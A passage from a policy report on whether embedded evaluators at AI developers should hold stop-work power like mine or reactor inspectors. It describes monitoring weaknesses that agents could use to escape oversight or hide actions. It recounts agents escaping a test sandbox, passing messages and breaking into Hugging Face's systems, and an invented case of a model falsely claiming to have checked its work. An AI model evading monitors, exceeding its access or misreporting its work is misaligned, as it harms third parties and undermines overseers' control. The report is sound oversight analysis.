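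The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors, as the NRC does by limiting a resident inspector to seven years at one plant. Seven years is a generous limit if a single earlier audit can make a difference. But a resident needs a long time to learn a reactor, and if the agency replaced him too often, it would lose some of the knowledge it put him there to gain.

Upper Big Branch showed the danger of having too many newcomers. An agency that rotates its staff has to keep good records, so that a warning like the one about the mine's 2004 methane burst reaches the next officials. It could also stagger the rotations, so that each site has one inspector who knows it well and one who has not yet got used to it. The NRC could do this easily, since its resident inspectors do not work alone.

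Rotating inspectors does nothing about pressure from their superiors, since anyone who replaced Driscoll Scanlan at Centralia would have had the same boss to fear. Protecting inspectors who act in good faith would help more. The majority in the M-Class case assumed that inspectors already have this protection, but it is hard to know whether inspectors believe they have it when they are deciding whether to idle a mine.

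Superiors can also push inspectors to stop too much, as MSHA did with its methane directive in the Cumberland case. The district manager may have done the same at Cottonwood by sending a second inspector after the first had let the scoops keep running.

The dispute over whether FirstEnergy's costs had swayed the NRC suggests that moving the decision to headquarters would not remove these pressures. A senior official is less likely than a resident inspector to have grown used to a plant's rusty filters, but more likely to take a call from the company's chief executive.

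## What outside evaluators at AI developers can do now

A resident inspector cannot order a reactor to shut down, but the agency he works for can. The *embedded evaluators* who have begun working inside AI companies do not work for an agency with that kind of power. They come from independent organisations and get access to a developer's systems, staff and records, in principle about as much as an employee has. They work at the developer's invitation and on terms it has agreed to. Under the terms known so far, they can report a danger but cannot stop the work that causes it.

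### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models before release by sending them tasks over the internet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that such tests miss dangers that depend on how a developer uses its own models. Companies increasingly use AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write code and run experiments. How much harm an agent could do depends on its permissions, the software that monitors it, and whether anyone responds to that software's alarms. An evaluator who can only send the model tasks learns little about any of these.

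Most of the paper's writers work at GovAI, an AI policy research group. The paper cites similar arrangements at banks, slaughterhouses and nuclear plants. For nuclear plants, it cites 10 CFR 50.70, which covers only a resident inspector's access. The NRC's power to issue immediately effective orders comes from a different rule, so an AI developer can grant similar access without accepting any similar power to issue orders.

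On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could remove confidential material from their reports, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

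OpenAI later signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. That is a looser promise than Altman's, because an independent assessor need not have an employee's access.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment took place before either pledge. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, sent one staff member to Anthropic for three weeks. The evaluator's job was to attack part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and see what got past it.

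One weakness was that the system monitored only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anyone could change that label by changing a single setting, so an agent could have avoided the monitoring entirely. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to people without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good argument for having outside evaluators inspect such systems directly.

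Another bug prevented monitoring of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts to do part of a job. Anthropic fixed the bug less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

But fixing a bug presumably takes little work, and Anthropic had invited METR to look for bugs. The pilot did not test whether the company would stop a training run for a month if that were the remedy. As Charnock and colleagues point out, METR's public report describes no formal procedure for escalating a problem that Anthropic declined to fix.

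METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on this exercise and on information from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose, but METR did not need their approval to publish the report.

METR later examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the basis for that estimate.

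Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is fair, since a report that sped up the whole industry would add to the risk METR was studying. He also wrote that this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised.

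### The investigations at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigate at its offices. It invited them for two days at first, then twice more, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

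The extra visits let the researchers ask how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, and they also requested a fuller set of transcripts. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

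The investigators were in roughly the position of a mine inspector who arrives after a fatal accident, except that a mine inspector has a say in when the area reopens, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to restart its work.

METR and Redwood ran a separate pilot at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, with one researcher from each organisation. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied them on site and supplied devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to bypass security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions.

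OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company told the researchers that it had since patched every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. In a mine, an inspector would have judged whether the problems were fixed, whereas these evaluators could only report the developer's own judgement.

These pilots are good evidence that a skilled outsider can find serious flaws within weeks. But in every case the company had asked for the examination, and the evaluators mostly found faults that it had strong reasons to fix.

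### The agreements of November 16

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for secretly working against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect such behaviour.
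- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also intends to have METR test its monitoring again.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- Goodfire, whose researchers study the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

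METR's task comes closest to watching dangerous work as it happens. Its staff will be able to sample checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and records of what the model did and what the monitoring flagged. An evaluator who found that a model was learning to deceive its developer might want the company to stop training it that day.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists conditions on access, payment, staff, disputes and publication, but none of them lets Transluce's staff halt training, delay a release or take a model out of use. The reported terms for the other three organisations don't give that power either.

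Transluce can escalate disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions, first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly, and the committee will receive its full, unredacted findings. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns. An evaluator might therefore get a release delayed by persuading the committee, but the committee would make the decision.

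### Is it employee-like access?

OpenAI describes the access as deep. It says the evaluators will use some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, and that this will help them find failures the company had not anticipated. It also says no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

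Critics compare the agreements with Altman's promise in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She thought interviews mattered because employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

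Apollo's terms give OpenAI tight control over those conversations. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must bring in OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

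Miners at Upper Big Branch had reason to keep quiet. An AI researcher worried about a training run would also need some courage to approach an evaluator who had to tell the company.

Mother Jones goes further, arguing that a review is not truly independent when OpenAI has the final say on so much. The magazine is not neutral, since its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its main facts match what the evaluators have published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more positive. He praises the choice of organisations and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to let them in, but he concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

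The critics are right about access. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR had proposed. OpenAI's better defence is that this is a first phase, and Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

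Some of the restrictions are easy to justify. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest, which is sensible when they will handle an unreleased model. Constantin reported on The Next Web, a technology news site, that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them (*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Publishing a way around the company's monitoring before it had a fix would help anyone who wanted to evade that monitoring.

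It is harder to defend the rule that stops Transluce from publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were internal. The Safety and Security Committee will see those results, but the public and other governments' regulators may not.

### Four places to take a serious finding

An evaluator who cannot stop work needs someone to tell. Charnock and colleagues set out four possible arrangements.

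With *no formal procedure*, the evaluator reports to the developer, which can respond however it likes. This is the easiest arrangement for a company to accept, and METR's first pilot seems to have used it. If the response is inadequate, the evaluator has no agreed next step.

A developer could instead require *a senior employee responsible for safety*, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, to review the findings and oversee the response. Someone would then be accountable if nothing happened. But this person works for the company and may play down a finding that would be expensive to act on, or may lack the authority to win an argument with the chief executive.

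The evaluator could also take unresolved concerns to *an oversight body*, such as the developer's board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This helps only if the body is independent of management and can compel it to act.

The last option is for the evaluator to send a largely unredacted report to *a government body*, in cases such as an imminent threat to safety or a possible breach of the law. A government may have powers to investigate or to require a remedy, which no evaluator has. But developers may be less willing to invite evaluators who could report them.

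Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the senior employee and the oversight body, and adding government escalation as the practice matures. None of the four arrangements gives the evaluator the power to stop work. In the first three, the evaluator's finding also stays inside the company that might have to pay for the stop. A resident inspector's finding goes up through a public agency, and even that route was slow at Davis-Besse.

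The paper doesn't specify which findings should trigger escalation. Defining "imminent danger" for mines took decades of disputes, even though most of the hazards were familiar. An evaluator who sees signs of deception in a partly trained model has no comparable definition to help her decide whether to call the board that night or put the finding in the quarterly report.

Charnock and colleagues do try to address other weaknesses seen in mines and reactors. They want evaluators present continuously, because a company can change its models and safeguards soon after a visit ends. They suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who do not work at the company check their findings. They would also protect evaluators from lawsuits over work within the agreed scope, and preserve their right to report serious dangers to the authorities. An evaluator with that protection could go to a government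 even if the contract did not provide for it.

They also consider unannounced visits, which would make it harder for a company to tidy up first, as Massey did at Upper Big Branch. One drawback they mention is that a developer might have to pause or change a large training run to accommodate the visit. So an evaluator might interrupt training by visiting, even though she could not order an interruption for safety.

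Another proposal, Whole-Lab Inspection, would let inspectors look at a developer's systems but not change them. That is a sensible security precaution, and it need not rule out stop-work power. A mine inspector can order a machine out of service without touching it, and an AI inspector could give the same kind of order if a statute allowed it.

### Who could order a halt

Some laws already require outside scrutiny of AI developers. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. California's SB 53 requires developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. These audits and summaries can reveal a danger but can't stop it.

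California also sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The lawsuit came months after the break-in and is not a substitute for the power to stop another one.

The European Commission has a more direct power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. It can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

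The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but they cannot issue the request themselves. The Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first and hear the company afterwards, a sequence the US Supreme Court accepted for strip mines.

Withdrawing a model from the European market might not stop its developer from using it in its California offices or training a successor. The Commission can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, and these might also cover what the company does internally. But it must first evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern, so this would be a slow way to deal with an agent that was already attacking another company.

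In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a US federal law for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would have to engage an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish a review.

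The framework offers lawmakers several ways to block unsafe models. In one, a government agency could ban a developer from deploying further models if it had skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator, or denied the evaluator enough time or access. The agency could also act if the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from the developer's models as deployed. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

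This makes the evaluator more important than in any of OpenAI's pilots, because her published finding could be the legal basis for a ban. Under one of the suggested safeguards, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. That would protect developers from an overzealous regulator, but it would also leave the agency unable to act if the evaluator missed the danger, as MSHA's inspectors missed the coal dust at Upper Big Branch.

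Anthropic also suggests lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for any remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might impose a provisional remedy at once, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This provisional remedy is the framework's closest equivalent to a mine inspector's order. The table compares the provisional remedy and the European power with that order, using the five questions from the start of this report.

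| Question | Mine inspector's imminent-danger order | Anthropic's framework | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The inspector at the mine | A government agency, or a court if lawmakers prefer | The European Commission |
| On what finding? | An imminent danger, with or without a violation | A missing or inadequate report or evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |
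| Over what? | The area or equipment affected | Deployment of further models and, in extreme cases, use of existing ones | The model's availability on the EU market |
| When does it take effect? | At once | Lawmakers would decide; possibly at once if a catastrophe is imminent | Normally after the company has had a chance to respond; sooner if urgent |
| Who can lift it? | An inspector, once the danger is gone | The ban ends when the developer corrects the violation; a court can refuse to uphold a provisional remedy | The Commission, or the EU courts on a challenge |

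The last two columns mainly cover releasing models and making them available. Neither includes halting a training run, although the embedded evaluators at OpenAI will be watching training and internal testing. Anthropic would give a company 15 days to report a critical safety incident, whereas a mine operator has 15 minutes to report a death.

Two American bills would give the decision to the executive branch. The FRONTIER Act would assign it to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act to the Department of Homeland Security. A cabinet department can act without waiting for a judge, but its head is a political appointee who may know little about a particular training run and would depend on someone closer to it for the facts.

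Anthropic's draft bill would define outside evaluators' role in supplying those facts and set a 72-hour deadline for their reports. The Commerce Department would then ask a federal judge to order a halt, as OSHA must. An evaluator would at least know whom to tell and by when, but the developer would not have to stop anything unless both the department and the judge agreed with the evaluator.

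## Should an inspector at an AI developer hold stop-work power?

Anyone who wants to give stop-work power to a person stationed at an AI developer, whether a government inspector or an embedded evaluator, has to defend five premises:

1. Some dangers at an AI developer turn into harm faster than an inspector can escalate them.
2. A person on site can recognise those dangers.
3. Stopping the work reduces the danger.
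4. A false stop costs little and is easy to undo.
5. Nobody can rely on the developer to stop itself.

All five conditions must hold for the same stop. A runaway agent may do harm within minutes, and pausing a training run may be cheap, but those facts do little to justify stop-work power if pausing the run would not stop the agent.

### Objections to the premises

The first premise looks doubtful because an inspector who can quickly reach top officials by telephone hardly needs to act alone. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a system for rushing urgent intelligence to the President and other top officials. It cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year, and State Department drills now aim for under ten minutes, as Hastings-Woodhouse recounts in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). She suggests copying it for a hypothetical government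 project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work.

But the official who takes the call still has to decide what to do, and may know nothing about the work. At OpenAI on July 19, 2026, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets less than three hours after the first alert. Hastings-Woodhouse also raises the possibility of an AI system improving itself beyond human control within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative, and it would probably also be too fast for a human inspector.

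Apollo Research, which now sends evaluators to OpenAI, disputes the second premise. It concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can, but argues that detecting *scheming*, where a model secretly works against its developer's intentions, takes different skills, which an outside group can build up by working with several companies. Apollo has an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound. It is a stronger argument for having outsiders investigate a model than for letting one of them decide quickly and alone whether to halt work.

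Inspectors also depend on what employees tell them. CNBC (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who followed the dispute may hesitate to talk to an inspector.

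Stopping the work may also leave much of the danger in place. The agents that read OpenAI's secrets on July 19 were not the ones that had attacked Hugging Face. Some, running on a different model, found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of a server. An order that stopped only the earlier agents would not have prevented this. The third premise therefore holds only if the order also covers whatever the agents were using to get out.

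Another worry is that a stop helps a less careful rival. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes the common view that if the US slows down and cannot check on China, it has no choice but to race. This is a serious objection to a year-long stop, but a much weaker one when the stop lasts only an afternoon.

On cost, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warns that clumsy government oversight could destabilise the industry and crash the stock market, though he supports outside evaluators. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone could use a safety stop as cover for sabotage. Whether the fourth premise holds depends mostly on what the inspector stops, since cutting off one agent would disrupt far less than switching off ChatGPT.

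OpenAI's reforms are the best argument against the fifth premise. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if the company's monitoring alerts them to a severe problem and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is stricter than a mine inspector's test, because doubt alone is enough reason to stop.

The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the rule, its employees apply it, and the company can change it at any time. Hastings-Woodhouse expects competition to weaken such commitments. She points out that in 2025 Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead.

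### The Hugging Face break-in, date by date

The break-in of July 2026 is a good test of these premises because OpenAI published a detailed timeline. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a software flaw and write a working attack on it. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they could download software packages from an internal server, Artifactory. They used flaws in that server to reach the internet, then searched for the test's answers.

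From July 11 to 13, an inspector who knew what was happening could have prevented most of the damage by cutting the agents off. The agents first extracted passwords from Hugging Face's working systems at 4:38 a.m. UTC on July 11, and first ran a command on its servers about eleven and a half hours later. Fortune (2026) reports that they took about 17,600 actions over the whole attack, which Hugging Face dates from July 9, and that most of these actions failed.

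But nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack. The main events happened between Friday evening and Sunday evening, San Francisco time, when an inspector who worked office hours would have been off duty. Hugging Face itself ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. An inspector with the authority to stop the agents could not have used it that weekend without knowing about the attack.

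On July 16, Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI was still running the test, but it was too late for stopping it to help Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

A resident inspector might have remembered that OpenAI's agents had taken over an internal server less than two weeks earlier, and wondered whether they had done this too. A precautionary halt could then have prevented the July 19 intrusion. But the inspector would have needed to make an inspired guess, and OpenAI's security staff, who had much the same facts, did not make that guess until July 20.

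The inspector's best chance to act quickly came on July 19 and 20. An alert went off at 12:03 p.m. UTC on July 19, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. The agents read the 956 secrets two hours and 40 minutes later. An on-call inspector with the power to stop the test before investigating might have prevented this. OpenAI's responders investigated first, and were still removing the agents' footholds in the early hours of July 20, UTC.

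Later on July 20, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face and blocked the test from running anywhere in the company. It took until July 23 to shut down the work it knew of involving that family of models, and until July 25 to stop all training and use of the main model. On July 29 it shut down one more copy from the family. An inspector could have ordered all of this on July 20. It is unclear how much that would have helped, because OpenAI had already cut the research systems' outside connections.

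The events most relevant to an inspector came before the attack. On May 26 an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27 an alert showed agents scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

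OpenAI's staff had detected the behaviour and had the authority to stop it, but they misjudged how serious it was. An inspector with stop-work power could have overruled them, and doing so would have interrupted only one test. I would not assume that the inspector would have done so, and a legislature should not assume it either. ExploitGym rewards agents for attacking software, so aggressive behaviour during the test was easy to dismiss, especially for an inspector who had worked beside the same staff for months.

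OpenAI also limited the review by METR and Redwood to the period from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so it did not ask the two groups to judge the June decision.

Power over restarting work might have helped more than power to stop it. On July 5, after the Artifactory server crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on July 7. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again through another flaw.

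A mine inspector would have kept the area closed until the cause of the danger was gone. OpenAI had repaired the server, but its agents were still inclined to break out of it. The managers responsible for incidents did not yet understand the message board's significance. An inspector who understood it could have kept the tests halted until someone had dealt with the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI therefore failed to detect the attack as it happened and showed poor judgement beforehand, but it always had the authority to stop the work. It says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, the next incident is more likely to depend on whether the people paged are willing to stop the work.

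### What would the order stop?

An order to an AI developer could cover anything from one agent to a service with millions of users. The costs differ enormously:

| What stops | Main cost of a false stop | How easily the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's access | An unfinished task | Within minutes |
| A model's use inside the company | Delayed work across many teams | Within hours, perhaps with an older model filling in |
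| A training run | Idle chips and some lost computing | By resuming from a saved checkpoint |
| A public service | Customers' lost work and income | The service can return quickly, but customers keep their losses |

Cutting off one agent disrupts so little that an inspector can often be wrong without doing much harm. Cutting off all access is harder. On July 20, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 software repositories that the agents had used for messages.

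Stopping a model's internal use carries risks that are easy to miss. Charnock and colleagues note that developers increasingly rely on their most capable models for safety-critical tasks. If one of those tasks is monitoring other agents, an order that switches off the model also ends that monitoring. An inspector should therefore ask what depends on the model before stopping it, much as Canadian nuclear inspectors warn a licensee first.

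A training run is expensive to interrupt but fairly easy to resume. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a four-hour pause wastes $800,000 of chip time. If the last checkpoint is half an hour old, the developer must also repeat $100,000 of computing. These figures are invented, and the real cost would be lower if other jobs could use the chips, or higher if the delay made the company miss a launch. Hastings-Woodhouse calls pausing a run technically uncomplicated, although getting the permissions takes longer.

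The fourth premise fails for an AI service open to the public. A hospital or a small business may depend on the service, and restoring it in the evening does not make up for losing it during the day. Going back to an earlier model would usually be less disruptive. If a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, an order to the company cannot recall the copies.

### Two invented cases

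Suppose a programming agent is allowed to reach only one package server. At 2:10 p.m. an inspector sees in the log that the agent has used the server to open an outside website, and three minutes later the agent opens another.

This case closely resembles finding methane at 5 percent in a mine. The inspector compares a reading with a limit and does not have to work out the agent's goals. Harm could follow within hours, and she can remove most of the danger by cutting the agent's connection. If someone had in fact approved the websites, the company has lost a few minutes.

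The comparison with methane in a mine is imperfect, because methane needs only a spark to explode, while most visits to a website are harmless. But the first outside page OpenAI's agents reached on July 8 was a public list of software bugs, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems. When a mistaken stop causes so little disruption, the inspector doesn't need a high probability of harm to justify one.

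In the second case, an evaluator samples checkpoints from a training run that has two months left. In 40 of 1,000 tasks, the model claims to have checked its work when it has not. In six of those, it also writes in its reasoning that the task may be a test.

The model may be learning to deceive, or it may have picked up a careless habit from its training data. More tests may not show which. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that leading models can often tell a test from real use, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model with this ability could look harmless in testing and behave differently once people start using it.

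This resembles the dispute over cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse, but it is harder to resolve in one respect. FirstEnergy could shut down the reactor and inspect the nozzles, but nobody can inspect a model in the same way to see whether it is deceptive. A pause would give the evaluators time, but they might be no more certain afterwards.

The training run also seems less urgent, since a model usually does most harm after deployment, but a model that has tools can do harm during training. On May 8, during a training run, one of OpenAI's agents got a spreadsheet task that it could not complete without the internet, and it tried to attack Artifactory to get access. An inspector could address that risk by ordering the company to restrict the model's tools immediately, while senior people decide whether to stop the run.

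### A definition of imminent danger for AI

The Mine Act's definition would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, since a stolen password is not death or serious physical harm. An AI counterpart might read:

> An imminent danger is a condition or practice in the training, testing or internal use of an AI system that could reasonably be expected to cause one of three harms before the developer is likely to find and correct the condition or practice. The harms are death or serious physical harm; unauthorised entry into, or serious damage to, other people's computer systems; and the loss of the developer's ability to stop the AI system.

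Under the Mine Act, a danger is imminent if it could cause harm before someone *can* correct it. A developer can often cut off an agent in seconds, so almost nothing an agent did would meet that test. The draft instead says "before the developer is likely to find and correct it", which includes the time the developer is likely to take to notice the problem and decide to act. If the inspector tells the company and it cuts the agent off immediately, she doesn't need an order.

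It is also hard to say what anyone could "reasonably expect" an agent to do. Even after more than a century of mine explosions, commissioners still disagree about sparks. Most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed, so an inspector who judged them one at a time would have thought each unlikely to succeed. She has to judge the whole series, including attempts the agent has not yet made.

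"Unauthorised" is hard to define in cyber tests, where agents are supposed to break into things. The inspector needs a written list, agreed before the test, of the systems each agent may reach. Otherwise she would be arguing with the test's designers about what they had meant to allow. Such a list would have made the scanning on June 27 much harder to dismiss.

The definition is weakest for the training run with signs of deception. A deceptive model could eventually lead to a loss of control, but perhaps not for months, so the mine commission's requirement of harm "within a short period of time" would probably rule out an order. Without that requirement, inspectors could stop almost any ambitious training run, because someone can always describe how it might end badly.

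Lifting a stop-work order could be just as hard, because evaluators have no agreed test for the absence of deception. Before training resumed, Hastings-Woodhouse would require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. She accepts that nobody can yet make a complete one for models much more advanced than today's, so the pause could last a very long time.

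A legislature could avoid some of these problems by setting a higher threshold. Leicht quotes the FRONTIER Act as referring to an "imminent risk of catastrophic harm". That threshold would protect developers from orders over minor incidents, but the attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified. A high threshold makes more sense for stopping a public service than for cutting off one agent, so a good law might set a different threshold for each.

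### Can a private evaluator hold the power?

A developer can agree by contract to stop work when an evaluator tells it to. If the developer breaks the contract, the evaluator can sue, but a lawsuit is little help against an AI agent that is already attacking another company.

A US statute that gave a private group the power to issue binding orders would be less certain to survive a court challenge. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a large enough majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a law that let private coal boards propose prices for a federal commission to approve. *Carter* is not an exact match, because an evaluator does not compete with the developer the way the coal producers competed with each other. Still, a law would be safer if the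 evaluator could only recommend a halt and a government official decided whether to order it.

Liability for a mistaken stop is a practical obstacle. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and announced about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026, according to CNBC. At the invented price above, wrongly stopping a training run for 15 days would cost $72 million in idle chips. An evaluator of that size could not risk that without protection from lawsuits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

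They also want alternatives to developers paying their own auditors. Anthropic is paying directly for evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. An evaluator with the power to halt a client's training run would have a strong financial reason not to use it.

### Four designs

Under **full on-the-spot power**, the inspector gives an order and the developer must obey until someone lifts it. One named person is accountable for the decision, along with the agency that employs her. This is the fastest design that relies on human judgement, and the easiest to abuse. For example, an inspector who has not received the documents she requested could pressure the developer by hinting, two days before a launch, that she is starting to see an imminent danger.

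A foreign government might also try to recruit her. AI Frontiers, which published the Whole-Lab Inspection proposal, argues that inspectors with read-only access would add little to the risk of theft, because trade secrets already leak through departing staff and hacking. That is a fair answer to worries about what an inspector might read, but it does not address the risk that a bribed inspector could halt a company's largest training run just as a rival catches up.

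An official who can dismiss an inspector can pressure her to stop one company and spare another. Leicht describes an American AI policy increasingly made through telephone calls from the White House. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting the government block a model's release over only four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It also calls for safeguards against political favouritism. An inspector's power would need similar limits. A private evaluator could hold the power by contract, but granting it to a private evaluator by statute would be the most legally doubtful of the four designs.

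Under a short hold, the inspector can stop the work for, say, four hours, after which it may resume unless a superior confirms the order. The inspector is accountable for the initial stop and the superior for any extension. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar power for staff inside a government AI project. Any technical employee could halt a training run but would have to justify it within about an hour, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. She compares this with Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

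The loss from a false stop is then capped, which also limits what an inspector could gain by threatening one. She could get around the limit by issuing one hold after another, so the law should forbid a second hold on the same facts. The larger risk is that her superior does nothing. At Davis-Besse, headquarters never issued its draft order, so under this design the reactor would have restarted by default. Requiring a written reason to release a hold would make such inaction harder.

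A contract could give a private evaluator this power. A statute that did so might also survive a legal challenge, since an official would make the lasting decision, but the evaluator alone would still bind the company for the first four hours.

Under **escalation with a deadline**, the evaluator reports the danger, and an official must decide within a fixed time whether to stop the work, which continues in the meantime. The official is accountable, and a written record shows when the warning arrived and how he responded. Private evaluators could take part with little legal difficulty because they only supply information. Leicht proposes a similar arrangement, in which embedded evaluators have what he calls a red button, which amounts to a phone call to someone in the government who can intervene.

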